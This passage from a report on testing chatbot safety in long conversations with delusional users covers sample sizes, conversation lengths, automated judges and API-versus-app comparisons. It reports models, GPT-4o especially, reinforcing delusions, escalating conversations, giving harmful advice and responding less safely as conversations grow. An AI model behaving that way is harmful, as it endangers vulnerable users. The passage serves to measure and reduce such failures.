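Each of the four numbers in the middle is p(1 − p) for one cell. This sample is large enough to show that the two effects differ, but it may be too small to show that one model's rate rose and the other's fell. Detecting the fall from 70% to 60% by itself takes 356 replies per condition.

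The eight-history design needs fewer replies than it seems to because every reply counts towards all three contrasts. With 74 replies for each history, the tester can compare 296 replies after safe advice with 296 after unsafe advice, then divide the same 592 replies by disclosure and again by length. Detecting an interaction, such as the voices changing the effect of unsafe advice by 10 points, takes about four times as many replies as detecting an average effect of 10 points.

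All these figures assume that the replies are independent. Twenty-five replies to the same request are not, because an easy request will produce mostly safe replies and a hard one mostly unsafe replies. If m is the number of replies per request and ρ is the correlation between replies to the same request, then

effective sample = total replies / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

With 12 requests, 25 replies to each and a correlation of 0.5 between replies to the same request, the 300 replies give only about as much information as 23 independent ones. Sampling more replies to each request would hardly help, because the equivalent number of independent replies can't exceed 24.

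Repeating a request still helps measure how consistent a model is. Testing each request both with and without the history also helps, because the request's difficulty then affects both conditions. If adding the history changes 15% of replies from unsafe to safe and 5% from safe to unsafe, about 155 requests, with one reply per condition, are enough to detect the 10-point gain.

A test needs many different histories as well as many different requests. Trying three hundred requests after Lee's conversation would measure the effect of that conversation precisely but reveal little about the effect of anyone else's. In *DelusionEval*, each user supplied between 3 and 99 excerpts, so the paper calculated uncertainty by resampling users and conversations instead of single replies. It also removed one user at a time and found that its main comparisons of model size and release date kept the same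 direction.

### How many lengths

Morrin reports that many tests use conversations of about five turns, whereas harmful conversations can run to hundreds of exchanges over days or weeks. Morrin recommends checking short tests against much longer conversations and reporting results turn by turn. OpenAI did this in October 2025 with a 40-turn test about suicide and self-harm instructions. The August version of GPT-5 gave desirable responses less often as the conversation got longer, while the October version was more stable.

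If safety rises and then falls as a conversation grows, a test that compares only two lengths can show either a gain or a loss, depending on which lengths it uses. Suppose a model's true rate of safe replies is 70% with no history, 82% after 10 messages, 78% after 50 and 62% after 350. Comparing no history with 50 messages shows an 8-point gain, and comparing no history with 350 shows an 8-point loss.

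Three conversation lengths could reveal the peak, but a curve with one bend fits any three points exactly, so a score that was high by chance would look the same as a real peak. A fourth length provides a check on the curve's shape, and a fifth would be better. The lengths should be closer together at the start, because several of the changes described earlier had already appeared by the first measurement.

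The tester then has to show both a rise to the peak and a fall after it. Using the same data to choose the peak and to test for the rise and fall makes chance findings more likely, so it is safer to locate the peak with one set of requests and run the test on another.

### Ceilings and unreliable judges

Final requests are most informative when the model sometimes fails them without a history, because a high starting score leaves little room for improvement. But if the tester keeps only the requests that a model failed on one attempt, the model's score will improve on the next attempt even if nothing has changed. The baseline therefore has to come from new replies, generated after the requests are chosen. The tester should also give every model the same requests, covering a range of difficulty, so that the selection does not favor one model.

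Automated judges make small effects harder to detect. The judge in *DelusionEval* was right 77.9% of the time in earlier work. If a judge with that accuracy is equally accurate with safe and unsafe replies, a true rise from 70% to 80% will appear as a rise from about 61% to 67%. Detecting it takes roughly 1,160 replies per condition, compared with 294 for a judge that makes no errors.

Judging errors are a bigger problem if the judge's accuracy depends on the history. Suppose a model replies safely 70% of the time, both with no history and after a long delusional conversation, and the judge recognises every safe reply. With no history, the judge mistakes 5% of the unsafe replies for safe ones. After the conversation it mistakes 25% of them, because they fit so well with what came before. The scores will be 71.5% and 77.5%, so the model will seem six points safer after the conversation when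 its behaviour is the same. To catch this, people need to check a random sample of the judge's decisions in every condition, without knowing which condition each reply came from. Hiding the condition is hard when a reply refers to the history.

Human graders don't always agree. In *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, two research assistants and GPT-5 graded every reply for eight behaviours. The assistants' scores correlated at 0.41 with each other and about 0.5 with GPT-5's. They agreed fairly well on whether a chatbot had referred the user to outside help (0.68) and hardly at all on harmful advice (0.09). The main results were the same whichever grader the researchers used, but a test that depended on the harmful-advice score alone would be unreliable.

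### The programming interface and the chat product

Most researchers access models through an API, while most people use an app. The Princeton audit compared the two by running 20-exchange conversations with GPT-4o and GPT-5, both in ChatGPT and through the API. The conversations began from 14 opening messages about conspiracies, manic or psychotic experiences and similar subjects. In ChatGPT, research assistants copied the messages across by hand and used temporary chats so that one conversation could not affect the next. The table gives the average score per reply, with the standard error in brackets. The score counts each instance of a behaviour and weights it from 1 to 3 by strength.

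| Model and interface | Harmful behaviours | Protective behaviours |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, API | 12.70 (1.48) | 0.29 (0.07) |
| GPT-4o, ChatGPT | 7.40 (1.33) | 2.39 (0.72) |
| GPT-5, API | 1.95 (0.65) | 5.05 (0.80) |
| GPT-5, ChatGPT | 2.26 (0.42) | 3.22 (0.66) |

GPT-4o behaved much worse through the API than in the app. GPT-5 did somewhat better through the API, but the evidence is weaker. Its difference in harmful behaviours is less than half a standard error, and its difference in protective behaviours is about 1.8 standard errors, just short of the usual threshold for significance. Testing through the API therefore exaggerated the contrast between the models. GPT-4o's score for harmful behaviours was 6.5 times GPT-5's through the API and 3.3 times in the app.

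The interface also affected how GPT-4o changed during a conversation. Through the API, it reinforced delusions and escalated the conversation more from the start, but after about 15 exchanges the two versions did so equally. Testing only the end of the conversation would have shown no difference between them.

The models in the app differed in a similar way, which was not visible in their averages. GPT-4o and GPT-5 referred users to outside help about equally often overall (0.81 and 0.85), but GPT-4o's referrals peaked at the fourth exchange and then declined, while GPT-5's increased until near the end. The exact shape of these curves is uncertain because each condition had only one conversation per opening message.

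OpenAI describes the API versions as the ones behind ChatGPT. The researchers suggest that system prompts, safety filters or a router that sends sensitive messages to another model could explain the differences. The system prompt clearly matters for Claude. Anthropic reports that on conversations about suicide and self-harm, Fable 5.1 scored 60% (±14 points) through the API without a system prompt and 94% (±7 points) with the claude.ai system prompt. The previous model, Fable 5, scored 58% and 100%.

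This is partly because Anthropic fixes some problems in the prompt instead of the model. It says updates to the claude.ai prompt largely dealt with regressions in how Fable 5 and Mythos 5 discussed suicide and self-harm. In its system card for Claude Sonnet 4.6, Anthropic warns that API users don't get such fixes unless they add them.

API tests are still useful despite these results, because injecting a history requires an API. The tester can run the eight histories through the API with and without the product's system prompt, if the company publishes it, then hold fewer ordinary conversations in the app to check that the results carry over.

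A model update between tests can also be mistaken for an effect of conversation history. In August 2025, GPT-5's API version scored about ten times higher for harmful behaviours than for protective ones on the 14 openings. By October, it scored about ten times higher for protective behaviours, according to the same kind of automated judge. A tester who ran the no-history condition in August and the long histories in October would have mistaken the update for an enormous effect of history. Running all the conditions in random order over a few days avoids this problem.

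### Finding a cause in training

The eight histories can show that one model imitates more than another, but not which part of the models' training caused the difference. To find the cause, researchers need to compare copies of one base model that differ in a single training choice.

To test whether safety training on long conversations helps, the researchers would train two copies of a model. One copy would learn from long conversations that each end with a dangerous request and a good answer. The other would learn from the same requests and answers as separate examples, and from the same conversations without the requests. The two copies would therefore read almost exactly the same text, joined together differently. The researchers would train both to imitate the same replies for the same number of steps, then give them the eight histories with new requests.

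Different effects of training would leave different patterns in the results, measured in log-odds:

| What the training does | Safety with no history | Effect of unsafe advice | Effect of mentioning voices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raises the starting point | Higher | Same | Same |
| Reduces imitation | Same | Smaller | Same |
| Teaches the model to ignore the history | Same | Smaller | Smaller |
| Improves the use of evidence | Same | Same | Larger |

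If the history contains only unsafe advice, a test can't distinguish a model that imitates the history less from one that ignores it altogether. The test also needs harmless requests, because a copy of the model that had only learned to refuse more would seem safer from the start.

The test needs more than one training run of each recipe, because the order of the examples and other random choices vary between runs and can produce different models. The sample size is the number of runs, however many replies each model gives. If the effect of unsafe advice varies between runs of the same recipe with a standard deviation of 5 points, five runs of each recipe would give about a 79% chance of detecting a 10-point difference between the recipes.

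The same experiment would work for other choices, such as warm versus neutral example answers, or a constitution of values versus a list of specific harms. Small open models make the repeated runs affordable, though larger models might respond differently. Companies could test some choices at full scale with models they already have. For example, OpenAI could give the eight histories to the two versions of a model that Yuan and colleagues compared.
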